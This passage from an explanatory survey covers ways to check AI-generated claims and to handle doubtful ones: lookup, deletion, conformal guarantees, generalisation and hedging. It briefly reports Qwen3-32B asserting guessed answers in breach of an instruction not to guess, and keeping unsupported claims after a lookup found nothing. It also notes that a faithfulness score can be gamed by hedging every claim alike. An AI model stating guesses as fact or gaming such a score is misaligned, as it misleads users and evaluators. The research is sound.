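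Models make similar mistakes when they judge the whole claim. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) started with true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, they identified the facts that can be read directly from the evidence, the relationships between those facts, and the conclusions that followed. They then corrupted one relationship or conclusion, for example by overgeneralising, and left the directly readable facts unchanged. For comparison, they used ordinary false claims, which differed from a true claim in a single prominent element such as a number or a name.

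All eight commercial models rejected fewer of the false combinations than of the ordinary false claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, rejecting 87% of the ordinary false claims about charts but only 61% of the false combinations. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell by only 2 to 5 points, but it was strict in general and accepted only 56% of the true claims about charts.

Liu, Rao and colleagues think the models check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the claim if that part holds. To test whether the models were overlooking evidence, the researchers gave them the relevant facts one by one, but this didn't consistently help. Explaining how the facts fitted together did help, so the models seem to struggle mainly with combining facts rather than finding them.

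One remedy is to tell the model to list every part of a claim and accept the claim only if the evidence supports them all. Given this instruction, Gemini 3.0 Flash caught more false combinations but also rejected more true claims. A developer who used the instruction to decide what to hedge would therefore hedge more true statements.

AtomCite has a related weakness with claims that the cited page partly supports. Qian and colleagues also ran it on 1,909 citation errors that models had made on their own, and it caught 97% to 99% of them. All the errors it missed were among the 240 partly supported claims, so it missed between about a tenth and a fifth of those, depending on the model.

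### Why "not supported" does not mean "false"

A checker may fail to find support because the evidence contradicts the claim, because the evidence doesn't mention it, or because the search missed the right passage. Many systems give all three cases the same label.

Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that human annotators had labelled "not supported". All came from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Thirteen directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. For seven, the annotators inferred an error because Wikipedia did not mention the claim, for instance when an actor's page did not list a film. Five were subjective statements. Of the remaining five, three were annotation mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one resulted from an error in Wikipedia.

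The label also depends on which source the checker uses. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A developer who deleted every rejected claim would therefore lose many sound ones.

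Even text that people wrote with citations often fails such a check. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined 1,485 Wikipedia articles about people. The body of the article did not support 19% of the claims in its introduction. They also checked claims in the body that cite a freely accessible source, and the cited source did not support 27% of them.

These figures are not error rates, because introductions often give a date or place of birth that appears nowhere else in the article, and many articles draw on books and paywalled newspapers that an automatic checker cannot read. The judgments are also imperfect. GPT-4o-mini made them, and its agreement with the human annotators was only moderate, about the same as their agreement with each other.

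Evidence can also be hard to find even when the source contains it. Some claims in the Wikipedia study needed two or three sentences of evidence, and these were almost nine sentences apart on average in the cited sources. With the best search method Walden and colleagues tried, retrieval scores fell by at least 12 points out of 100 for each additional sentence of evidence a claim needed.

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedGEO*, isolated the effect of missing evidence in an experiment on product search. For each of 50 searches, a model scored five product descriptions for relevance, from 0 to 100. One description contained additional claims about the product. A packet of shop listings, customer reviews and certification records determined which of those claims had support, and the researchers subtracted

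penalty = 40 × unsupported relevant claims ÷ all relevant claims

from the description's score. With all the records in place, descriptions with honest additions reached the top three in 75% of cases, and descriptions with fabricated additions in 43%.

Xia and colleagues then removed the records behind the honest claims without changing the descriptions. With half of the records gone, the honest descriptions reached the top three in 60% of cases. With all of them gone, the figure was 45%, almost the same as for fabricated text. When the researchers instead added records that supported the fabricated claims, the share of those descriptions reaching the top three rose from 43% to 65%, as if there were no penalty.

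A checker with better judgment would not have helped the honest descriptions, because the researchers already knew which claims had a record in the packet and used that as the verdict. Since they removed the records on purpose, the experiment shows who is at risk but not how often this happens in practice. Xia and colleagues warn that such a penalty could disadvantage small publishers that others have written little about, and a small museum is in the same position.

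Sometimes a claim is true but its citation is bad. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an AI-written investment report that correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a web page that had never existed. A checker that only follows citations would find no support, while one that searches more widely would confirm the figure.

Liu, Rao and colleagues distinguish two rules for handling claims that the evidence doesn't address. Under a closed-world rule, the checker rejects every claim that the evidence doesn't support. Under an open-world rule, it rejects only claims that the evidence contradicts. If the checker can only accept or reject, the closed-world rule leads it to reject true claims that nobody has documented, and the open-world rule leads it to accept fabrications that the evidence doesn't contradict. A system that can also hedge could mark claims that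 the evidence doesn't address as uncertain.

### How far to trust a verdict

Automatic judges can be too strict or too lenient. VeriScore's mistakes were mostly rejections of claims it should have accepted. The three judges that Xia and colleagues tested were too lenient. The best found 82% of the unsupported claims and the worst only 27%, although at least nine in ten of the claims they flagged lacked support. None of the three agreed with human labels closely enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

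The form of the evidence also affects accuracy. AtomCite wrongly flagged 44% to 49% of 450 correct citations when it had only text that software had extracted from the scans, but 5% to 12% when it had the page images. When text and image mildly disagree, AtomCite normally uses the verdict based on the image. When Qian and colleagues used the more pessimistic verdict instead, accuracy with Gemini fell from 93.7% to 86.3%. As with split claims, requiring everything to agree led the system to reject many sound claims.

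Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Schopf and colleagues found nearly identical cases with different labels in their data. When a claim contained information missing from the source, annotators sometimes marked it contradicted and sometimes unverifiable. Some annotators accepted claims that the source only implied, while others wanted an explicit statement.

In *DeepFact*, Huang (2026) reports that PhD-level specialists working without help correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims from AI-written research reports. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which an automatic checker could challenge a label with evidence and the specialists settled the dispute. People seem to be much better at reviewing a reasoned objection than at labelling a difficult claim from scratch.

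### Two checks of the museum answer

Suppose Ana and Ben both carefully check the four claims about the Skerry Lamp Museum. Ana accepts only claims stated in the leaflet. Ben also uses an encyclopedia and the museum's website, and he accepts reasonable inferences.

| Claim | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The museum displays 212 lighthouse lamps. | Supported | Supported |
| The museum relies on donations. | Not addressed | Supported |
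| The Fresnel lens is named after the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel. | Not addressed | Supported |
| The museum opened in 1974. | Not addressed | Contradicted: the website gives 1988 |
| Share supported | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Neither has made a mistake. They would agree about Fresnel once Ana opened the encyclopedia, and about the year once she visited the website. They might still disagree about the donations after sharing documents, because Ana could refuse to accept an inference.

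Their scores also depend on how they split the answer into claims. If they divided the Fresnel sentence into three claims (the lens is named after him, he was French, he was a physicist), Ana's score for the same answer would fall to 1 of 6, or 17%, and Ben's would rise to 5 of 6, or 83%.

Ben can replace 1974 with 1988 because his source "contradicted" the model's year. Ana's result was "not addressed" because the leaflet gives no opening year, so she can't tell whether the model guessed correctly.

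## Looking up, deleting or generalising a doubtful claim

Besides demoting a doubtful claim, a system can look up the missing evidence, delete the claim, or generalise it, for example by changing "in 1874" to "in the 1870s".

### Looking up the missing evidence

A model with access to a search tool doesn't always use it when it should. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two models small tables of five candidates and asked whether exactly one candidate met a rule, such as having "YES" in every required field. One field that could change the result was marked as not supplied, which the instructions defined as unknown, not false. The instructions also prohibited guessing and included the field's location, so the model could look it up with one tool call.

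Qwen3-32B called the tool in 469 of 512 responses. In 33 of the others, it declared one candidate established without looking up the missing field. In one response, it first wrote in its reasoning that the field could change the result, then treated the missing value as a "no". Bronder ran each of 256 prompts twice, and 29 of the 31 prompts that led to an unsupported claim did so only once, so chance played a large part in these failures. The other model, Google's Gemma 4, called the tool all 512 times.

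Bronder then returned to the point where Qwen had made each of the 33 claims and supplied a reply from the tool, trying three versions that differed by only one character. Qwen withdrew all 33 claims when the reply ruled them out. It kept all 33 when the reply supported them, and also when the reply gave no value for the field.

Real searches often find nothing, and the third result suggests that a model may then keep stating its guess as fact. The developer would still have to delete, generalise or demote the claim.

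Bronder also tested an automatic checking rule, in which a program tries every possible value of the missing field. If different values lead to different right answers, but the model has still declared a candidate established, the program looks up the field and gives the model the result. The program can do this without being given the right answer.

In a separate test of 64 cases, Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The rule triggered 21 lookups, after which Qwen corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 lucky ones, now supported by evidence. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64.

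The rule worked so well partly because the task was artificial. The table showed which value was missing, and the program had a list of every possible value. A sentence such as "The museum opened in 1974" doesn't show that the year is a guess, so a developer would need one of the imperfect detectors described earlier to decide when to search. The tool also returned clear, correct evidence whenever the rule called it, which a web search may not do.

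The experiment did not measure how often the rule would trigger unnecessary lookups. It included 32 complete tables as controls, but Bronder deliberately supplied redundant evidence for 30 of them. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which search agents systematically overused their tools, so unnecessary searching is a real problem.

### Deleting claims with a guarantee

A system that deletes doubtful claims needs a threshold for how doubtful is too doubtful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose one so that everything left in an answer is true with a set probability, such as 80%. Their method, conformal factuality, has four steps:

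1. Collect n answers to typical questions and split them into claims. Give each claim a confidence score, and have people label it true or false.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. This is just above the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none.
3. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the failure rate the developer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
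4. In every new answer, delete the claims that score below this threshold.

Suppose a developer has labelled nine answers, whose thresholds are 0, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, α is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.72. In the earlier example, a detector scored the museum claims at 0.97 for Fresnel, 0.95 for the lamps, 0.7 for the year and 0.6 for the donations. The system would delete both the wrong year and the true claim about donations, because both score below 0.72.

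A target of 90% would raise the threshold to the ninth value, 0.90. A target of 95% would require a tenth value, but there are only nine, so the developer would have to label at least 19 answers.

The guarantee assumes that the new question is of the same kind as the nine labelled ones. If we rank the thresholds that all ten answers need from lowest to highest, the new answer's threshold is then equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth labelled value, 0.72, in which case a threshold of 0.72 removes every false claim from the new answer.

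The 80% guarantee means that every remaining claim should be true in at least 80% of answers. This is an average over all questions, so the rate could be much lower for a particular subject. The proof assumes that the labels are right and that the labelled and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The guarantee would hold even with random confidence scores, but the system would have to delete many more true claims.

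Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 answers from each of three data sets, which they labelled themselves. They scored each claim by how many of five further answers contained it. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. For questions typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points.

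In mathematics, the same gain required removing only about a tenth of the claims. But deleting a step from a solution can leave later steps that depend on it without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to also require the remaining claims to be coherent.

### Guarantees that empty answers satisfy

An answer with no claims has no false claims, so it counts as a success. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, answered questions from documents retrieved in several steps. Without deletion, 56% to 76% of answers contained only supported claims, depending on the model and the set of questions. With deletion and a target of 95%, 96% to 97% did.

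However, only 4% to 31% of the claims remained, and 49% to 90% of the answers were empty. The guarantee held only when these empty answers were counted. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on Google searches, 90% of the answers were empty and only 72% of the rest were fully supported.

Part of this drawback comes from the design. Each threshold was based on 30 labelled answers. For a 95% target, the threshold's rank among those answers is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the most demanding answer set the threshold for all the others. The confidence score was also weak, since it was high whenever a retrieved document resembled both the question and the claim, and a claim with the wrong year can resemble a document almost as closely as one with the right year.

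In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that strict targets produced empty or uninformative answers. The guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the labelled ones or when the researchers added distracting material. In their tests, small entailment models scored claims at least as well as language models asked for their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

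### The price in correct answers

Yona and colleagues estimated how many right answers would be lost by deleting doubtful ones. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the confidence scores of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions and adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71. They then withheld the answers with the lowest scores until only 5% of all questions received a wrong answer.

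This discarded 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range found in published work, the loss was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. The table shows these results per 100 questions.

| AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
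| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 8% |
| 0.95 | more than 71 | 5 | fewer than 24 | less than 7% |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those left unanswered. With an AUROC of 0.71, 12% of the answers that users receive are still wrong, and lowering that share to 5% would sacrifice even more right answers.

The simulation withholds whole answers, but the same calculation applies to deleting claims from a longer text. Two detectors with the same AUROC can remove different numbers of correct claims, because the exact number depends on how the scores are distributed. Yona and colleagues write that no reported method comes close to an AUROC of 0.95 on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. The probes trained by Obeso and colleagues reached that level on trivia questions, but only about 0.9 on long answers.

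### Generalising from sampled answers

A vaguer claim keeps some of the information that deletion would remove. In Conformal Linguistic Calibration, a method from Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, the other answers that a model might have given determine how vague the claim should be:

1. Sample 100 answers to the question and group those that mean the same thing.
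2. Start with the most common answer and add the answers closest to it in meaning until the set covers a required number of the 100.
3. Ask a language model to write a claim that fits every answer in the set but none of the others.
4. Use labelled questions to choose the required number, so that the error rate will, with high probability, stay below a chosen limit.

The second step adds the answers closest to the most common one, rather than the next most common, because close answers are easier to summarise. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if the model answered 2016 more often than 2019.

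In the third step, the prompt describes the answers as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken. Without this framing, the language model often wrote a claim that didn't cover the false answers in the set.

In the earlier museum example, the model gave 1974 in six of ten answers, 1981 in three and 1969 in one. To cover seven answers, the method would add 1969, which is closer to 1974 than 1981 is, and might write "between 1969 and 1974". To cover all ten, it might write "between 1969 and 1981". Both ranges are wrong, because the museum opened in 1988. Generalising from samples works only if the truth is close to the answers the model gives.

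Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA and on Google searches, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct answering and GPT-4o rewriting. The error rate stayed within the chosen limits. On SimpleQA, the method was also far more accurate than a system that abstained when the 100 answers disagreed too much. One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. As the required number rose, the answer changed from "Kiev / Kyiv" to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". A reader learns little more than the country from the longer answer.

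The comparison with abstention favours the vague answers. The grader is instructed to accept "Living thing" or "Something" when the right answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. These answers are true, but no more useful than "I don't know". Jiang and colleagues argue that their method mostly avoids such trivial answers because its accuracy stays close to the target instead of far exceeding it. They also found that answers became steadily less informative as accuracy rose.

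Sampling 100 answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues used about 3,800 rewritten claims to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generalise a claim in one step. When the trained model rewrote claims from biographies, the share supported by Wikipedia increased. Without this training, the model did not reliably match its rewrites to the requested level of confidence.

### Generalising claim by claim

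*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces Selective Abstraction, a method for long answers. The model first writes an answer, splits it into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. For every claim below a threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and scores those too. The system picks the most specific version that passes the threshold, or deletes the claim if none does. The model then combines the selected claims into a new text.

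For the museum, the model might give "in 1974" a confidence of 40%, "in the 1970s" 60% and "in the second half of the twentieth century" 95%. With a threshold of 50%, it would select "in the 1970s", which is false, but with a threshold of 90% it would select "in the second half of the twentieth century", which is true.

To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much information a vaguer claim retains. They count how many entities of the same kind fit the claim:

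information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of about 0.39, and "born in England" about 0.28. Changing London to England keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. The measure treats every entity as equally likely and doesn't account for whether the reader needed to know the city.

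Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. They plotted the share of claims that Wikipedia did not support against the share of information kept, and used the area under this curve as their overall measure of error. Compared with deletion, Selective Abstraction reduced this area by 21% on average for biographies and 13% for the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for biographies by GPT-5.2.

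A simpler method, in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim once instead of producing a series of versions, did almost as well as Selective Abstraction. Selective Abstraction reduced the area by only 7% more on average for biographies and 8% for the other questions. Most of the benefit may therefore come from rewriting individual claims rather than from the series.

In a biography of the film director George Cukor by the small model gpt-oss-20b, 70% of the claims lacked support. A threshold of 75% lowered this to 38% and kept 68% of the information, but the text still gave a wrong date of death because the model had assigned it high confidence. A threshold of 98% produced vague sentences such as "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." Only 17% of the claims in that version lacked support, but only 18% of the information remained.

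Goren and colleagues tested whether vaguer answers are more useful by having GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 pairs of original and generalised answers, with no labels to show which was which. The model chose the generalised answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the model on 25.

The result was the opposite for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models that wrote the answers. Its original answers won 12 comparisons and lost 3, with 5 ties. In many of these comparisons, the two versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. Twenty pairs are not many, but the result suggests that generalising helps less when the original answer has few errors to remove.

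Selective Abstraction also increased the average time the larger gpt-oss-120b took to write a biography from 109 to 281 seconds. At a threshold of 80%, it lowered the share of unsupported claims from 81% to 64%. Letting the model reason for longer instead took 231 seconds and lowered the share only to 79%.

### When each treatment fits

Looking up a claim is the best first step when a reliable source probably covers it and avoiding an error is worth the effort of a search. Of these treatments, only looking up can replace a wrong year with the right one. The developer still needs a plan for claims the search finds nothing about.

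Deletion suits claims that would do much more harm if false than if missing, such as the dose of a drug. It also suits incidental details that the reader would not miss. When the detector is weak, deletion removes many true claims along with the false ones. A developer who wants to guarantee a level of accuracy needs labelled answers to the same kinds of questions that users ask.

Generalising works for dates, places and quantities if the vaguer version is still useful to the reader. "In the 1870s" is enough for someone who wants to know what period a building belongs to, but not for someone planning its 150th anniversary. Generalising also doesn't help if the model invented the whole event. If a museum has never won an award, changing "it won an award in 1992" to "it won an award in the 1990s" leaves the claim false.

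## The argument for hedging a doubtful claim instead of removing it

A search for evidence often finds nothing, and deleting or generalising a claim loses information. Yona and colleagues recommend keeping the claim and stating how unsure the model is, which they call faithful uncertainty. Their argument has four steps:

1. Models cannot perfectly separate their true answers from their false ones.
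2. A developer who wants very few errors must therefore delete many true answers.
3. A model can still report how unsure it is of each answer.
4. A false answer with an honest hedge is a hypothesis for the reader to consider, so it does less harm than a confident error.

The argument concerns short factual questions with one clear answer, which the model answers without a search tool. These questions are typically obscure, such as which American television station first showed a certain Canadian reality series. Yona and colleagues exclude long texts and disputed claims, although they suggest that a model could flag a single date or line of code within a longer answer.

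### Testing the four steps

The first step, that a model cannot perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, is easy to accept. The argument also requires the separation to be poor, because a model that separated them almost perfectly could delete its errors and lose few right answers. Besides the AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85, Yona and colleagues cite results on SimpleQA Verified. Most frontier models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The models with few errors declined many questions, and no model combined few errors with many right answers.

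Newer models may be closing this gap. On AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave very few wrong answers and a fair number of right ones. But its scores don't show how many of the answers it withheld would have been right, so it may still be withholding many true ones.

If 100 answers all have a well-calibrated confidence score of 0.6, about 60 of them are right and about 40 are wrong. Because the answers share a score, the developer must either keep the errors or lose the right answers too. The overall share of right answers lost to deletion depends on the target error rate. The simulation by Yona and colleagues lost about half of them because its target was strict.

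The third step relies on the difference between answering correctly and hedging faithfully. To give the right opening year for a museum, a model needs a fact it may never have learned, but to hedge faithfully it needs only its own intrinsic confidence, which anyone can estimate by asking the question several times. A program could already do this and add the hedges, though the model would have to generate the extra answers. Getting a model to hedge faithfully in a single attempt is harder. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure, instead of using its own confidence.

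Even a faithful hedge indicates only that the model might answer differently next time. This is useful if the answers that vary also tend to be wrong. Hedging therefore relies on the same imperfect signal that led deletion to remove so many true claims, and it will mark many true claims as uncertain. But these mistakes do less harm than deleting the claims, because the reader can still use a true claim with a needless "probably".

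For the fourth step, Yona and colleagues compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust because the doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. But a doctor can usually give reasons for a hypothesis and order a test to settle it. The hedged sentence about the museum's donations is like such a hypothesis, but the hedged opening year is useful mainly as something to look up.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

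OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a hedged wrong answer below no answer. The full order, from best to worst, is:

1. confident right answer
2. hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. hedged wrong answer
5. confident wrong answer

Yona and colleagues call an appropriately hedged error "a useful hypothesis", while OpenAI would have preferred no answer. The two views are compatible if the model cannot determine in advance whether its answer is wrong. Hedging can then be a good choice overall, even though some hedged answers turn out to be wrong and would have been better left out.

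OpenAI uses MD5 hashes, which are strings of 32 characters that a program computes from a text, to illustrate guesses that are unlikely to be right. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may have memorised it and can give it. OpenAI treats "If I remember correctly" in front of the right hash as a minor fault. The model has probably not memorised the hash of "gremlin", and it has practically no chance of guessing it from 2¹²⁸ possible hashes. It should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Writing "I believe it's" before a wrong hash violates the guidance, though OpenAI considers it worse to give the same hash without a hedge.

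The document also combines hedging with the other treatments. A model that lacks confidence should use a tool to find out more, hedge its answer, or explain that it can't give a confident one. It should leave out uncertain details that aren't essential and round uncertain quantities, such as "over 100" extinct species instead of 127. It should express doubt in ordinary words such as "I think" and give percentages only when asked.

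Under faithful uncertainty, the wording of a claim depends only on the model's intrinsic confidence. OpenAI also wants models to consider the consequences of an error and whether knowing about the doubt would, or should, change what the user does. A model might therefore hedge a claim about a medicine more strongly than an equally doubtful claim about a film. If the two hedges suggested different probabilities to a reader, at least one would score lower on faithfulness.

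These rules date from October 2025, when OpenAI said that its models did not yet fully follow the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the ranking. Kalai and colleagues cite the December version and shorten its ranking to correct answer, no answer, wrong answer, leaving out hedged answers.

### When to assert, hedge or abstain

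A ranking doesn't settle when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. Suppose a flat right answer is worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.7, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.3 and a flat wrong answer −1. These invented values follow OpenAI's order. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average value of each choice is

assert: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

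hedge: 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3

abstain: 0

If p is the chance that an answer is right, hedging scores better than abstaining when p is above 0.3 and better than asserting when p is below 0.7. For the 100 answers with a 60% chance of being right, asserting scores 20 points, hedging 30 and abstaining none.

The band moves when errors cost more. Let h be the value of a hedged right answer, w the cost of a hedged error and L the cost of a flat error. Hedging is then best when p lies between

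w/(h + w) and (L − w)/(L − w + 1 − h)

The table keeps h at 0.7. Its last column shows the confidence above which asserting a claim scores better than abstaining if the model can't hedge. This threshold, L/(1 + L), comes from the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues.

| Cost of a flat error | Cost of a hedged error | Hedge when p is between | Threshold without hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.50 |
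| 3 | 0.9 | 0.56 and 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 0.79 and 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 and 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.30 and 0.97 | 0.90 |

Across the first three rows, both kinds of error become more harmful together, so the band moves up and narrows. The model should hedge an answer with a 60% chance of being right in the first two rows, but withhold it in the third. The third row might apply to a drug dose, if some patients would take it despite a "probably".

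In the last two rows, the penalty rises only for errors stated without a hedge, perhaps because readers check every hedged claim before acting on it. The lower edge of the band stays at 0.30 and the upper edge rises, so the model should hedge more of the claims it would otherwise assert.

The band disappears if w is at least h × L, which with the original values means a penalty of 0.7 or more for a hedged error. Hedging can therefore be the best choice only if it reduces the harm of a false claim by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of a true one. Only experiments with readers can show whether it does, and OpenAI's ranking doesn't guarantee it. If a hedged right answer were worth 0.3 and the penalty for a hedged error were 0.5, the order would be the same but hedging would never be the best choice. OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.

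### The calculation with real answers

The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often doubtful answers are right. It tested four models with and without a consistency check, which compares two answers. The difference between the two sets of results shows approximately what the models withheld when the check was used. The table shows the number of answers per 100 questions and the best treatment under the original values, which range from 1 for an unhedged right answer to −1 for an unhedged wrong one.

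| Model | Right among answers that failed the check | Best treatment | Right among answers that passed | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 of 29 (34%) | Hedge, narrowly | 61 of 70 (87%) | Assert |
| GPT-5 | 7 of 37 (19%) | Abstain | 42 of 56 (75%) | Assert |
| Grok 4 | 13 of 45 (29%) | Too close to call | 36 of 51 (71%) | Too close to call |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 13 (23%) | Abstain | 34 of 54 (63%) | Hedge |

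Hedging the answers that failed the check, instead of withholding them, would have raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by about 1 point per 100 questions and lowered GPT-5's by about 4.

Claude Opus 4.5 should have hedged the answers that passed the consistency check. Because it gave them consistently, hedging based on that check would have left them unmarked. A developer who wants to apply the calculation therefore needs labelled answers to measure how often the model is right at each level of intrinsic confidence.

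The results are less discouraging than they look. Comparing two answers is a crude test, and more samples might separate the failed answers worth hedging from those worth dropping. SimpleQA is also hard, and in a text where most claims are true, a larger share of the flagged claims will be true. In the earlier example of 100 claims, 15 of the 35 flagged claims were true, or 43%, which is well inside the band for hedging.

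### Fewer hallucinations, but as many falsehoods

Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning incorrect information without appropriate qualification. An obvious objection is that this definition lets a developer report fewer hallucinations by hedging false claims instead of removing them. In the example of 100 claims, hedging left every false claim in the text.

The objection is right about the count, so a developer who reports confident errors should also report the total number of false claims. Hedging may still be useful, because a false claim may do less harm with a hedge than without one. Nearly all the researchers Kim and colleagues surveyed also wanted the distinction.

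It is harder to define "appropriate" qualification. If any hedge counts, a model can eliminate its hallucinations by writing "possibly" before every claim. A stricter definition would accept only faithful hedges, but an evaluator would then have to measure the model's intrinsic confidence in every claim, usually by sampling many more answers. This takes much more computation than checking claims against an answer key.

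### Decisive answers, more knowledge and better detectors

Developers might worry that users prefer decisive answers and see hedges as a sign of incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't apply to creative writing and that hedges in a longer text can apply only to the doubtful parts. A programmer may welcome a warning on one doubtful line of code, even if a disclaimer on every answer would be a nuisance.

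This reply addresses the annoyance but not the effect on training. If human raters prefer confident answers, post-training can remove useful hedges along with the useless ones. However, user preferences are less clear than the objection suggests. In March 2026, OpenAI cited user feedback when it changed GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing".

A second objection is that work on hedging takes effort away from making models more knowledgeable. Yona and colleagues regard the two as complementary and note that companies already have strong reasons to improve their models' knowledge. Recent progress on AA-Omniscience supports part of the objection, but the best model still fails to correctly answer about a fifth of the questions, and it needs some way to handle them.

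Search tools reduce the need for stored knowledge, but Yona and colleagues argue that these tools make a model's awareness of its own uncertainty more important. That awareness has to guide when the model searches and how much weight it gives a result that conflicts with what it learned in training. In Bronder's experiment, Qwen3-32B kept its unsupported claims when the lookup returned nothing, which is a further reason to hedge.

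Others would work on better detectors instead, because they think models contain a representation of truth that current probes detect poorly. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a representation covers every obscure fact, and prefer to use the confidence signals that already exist. They cite evidence that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models, even though they hallucinate more.

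The case for hedging depends on detectors remaining imperfect. An almost perfect detector would flag very few true claims, so there would be little to gain from hedging flagged claims instead of removing them. Until one exists, a better detector also improves hedging, because the claims it flags are more likely to be false.

Better detectors could, however, conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a model answers 1974 all ten times it is asked when the museum opened, but a probe correctly indicates that the year is probably wrong. A faithful answer would still state the year flatly, but a hedged one would serve the reader better. Faithfulness is valuable mainly as a substitute for knowing how likely a claim is to be true, and a developer who has a better estimate should use it.

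### Confident mistakes and uniform hedges

Faithful uncertainty does not address errors that the model makes with high intrinsic confidence. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will fix them. The wrong answers that passed the consistency check show that such mistakes can be a large share of all errors.

Hedging other claims might even make these mistakes more dangerous, because a reader who finds the hedges informative has good reason to trust the unhedged claims more. In the example of 100 claims, some extra trust would be justified, but the reader could not tell from the wording which five unhedged claims were false.

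A model can also hedge too evenly. Suppose it makes 100 claims, of which 50 have a 90% chance of being true and 50 have a 40% chance. Under the original values, it would score 30 points on average by asserting all of them, 35 by hedging all of them, and 45 by asserting the first group and hedging the second. Hedging everything beats asserting everything here only if readers keep taking the hedges seriously, which seems unlikely when every sentence has one.

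Yona and colleagues agree that uniform hedging carries no information about particular claims, and they require each hedge to match the model's confidence in that claim. When averaging faithfulness to compare models, they give each level of intrinsic confidence equal weight, because otherwise a model with high confidence in nearly every claim could score well by never hedging. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and they describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence.

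A model that hedges every claim equally can score higher than one that states everything flatly. Suppose a model words every claim so that readers give it a 50% chance of being true. Its intrinsic confidence ranges from 0 to 1, so the gap between wording and confidence is at most 0.5 and averages 0.25 across that range. The faithfulness score is therefore 0.75, which is above the typical score of the leading models. A developer who trained a model on this score alone could end up rewarding it for putting the same "maybe" in front of every claim, so the evaluation also has to test whether the hedges become stronger as the model's confidence falls.

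## Rules that give each claim a status

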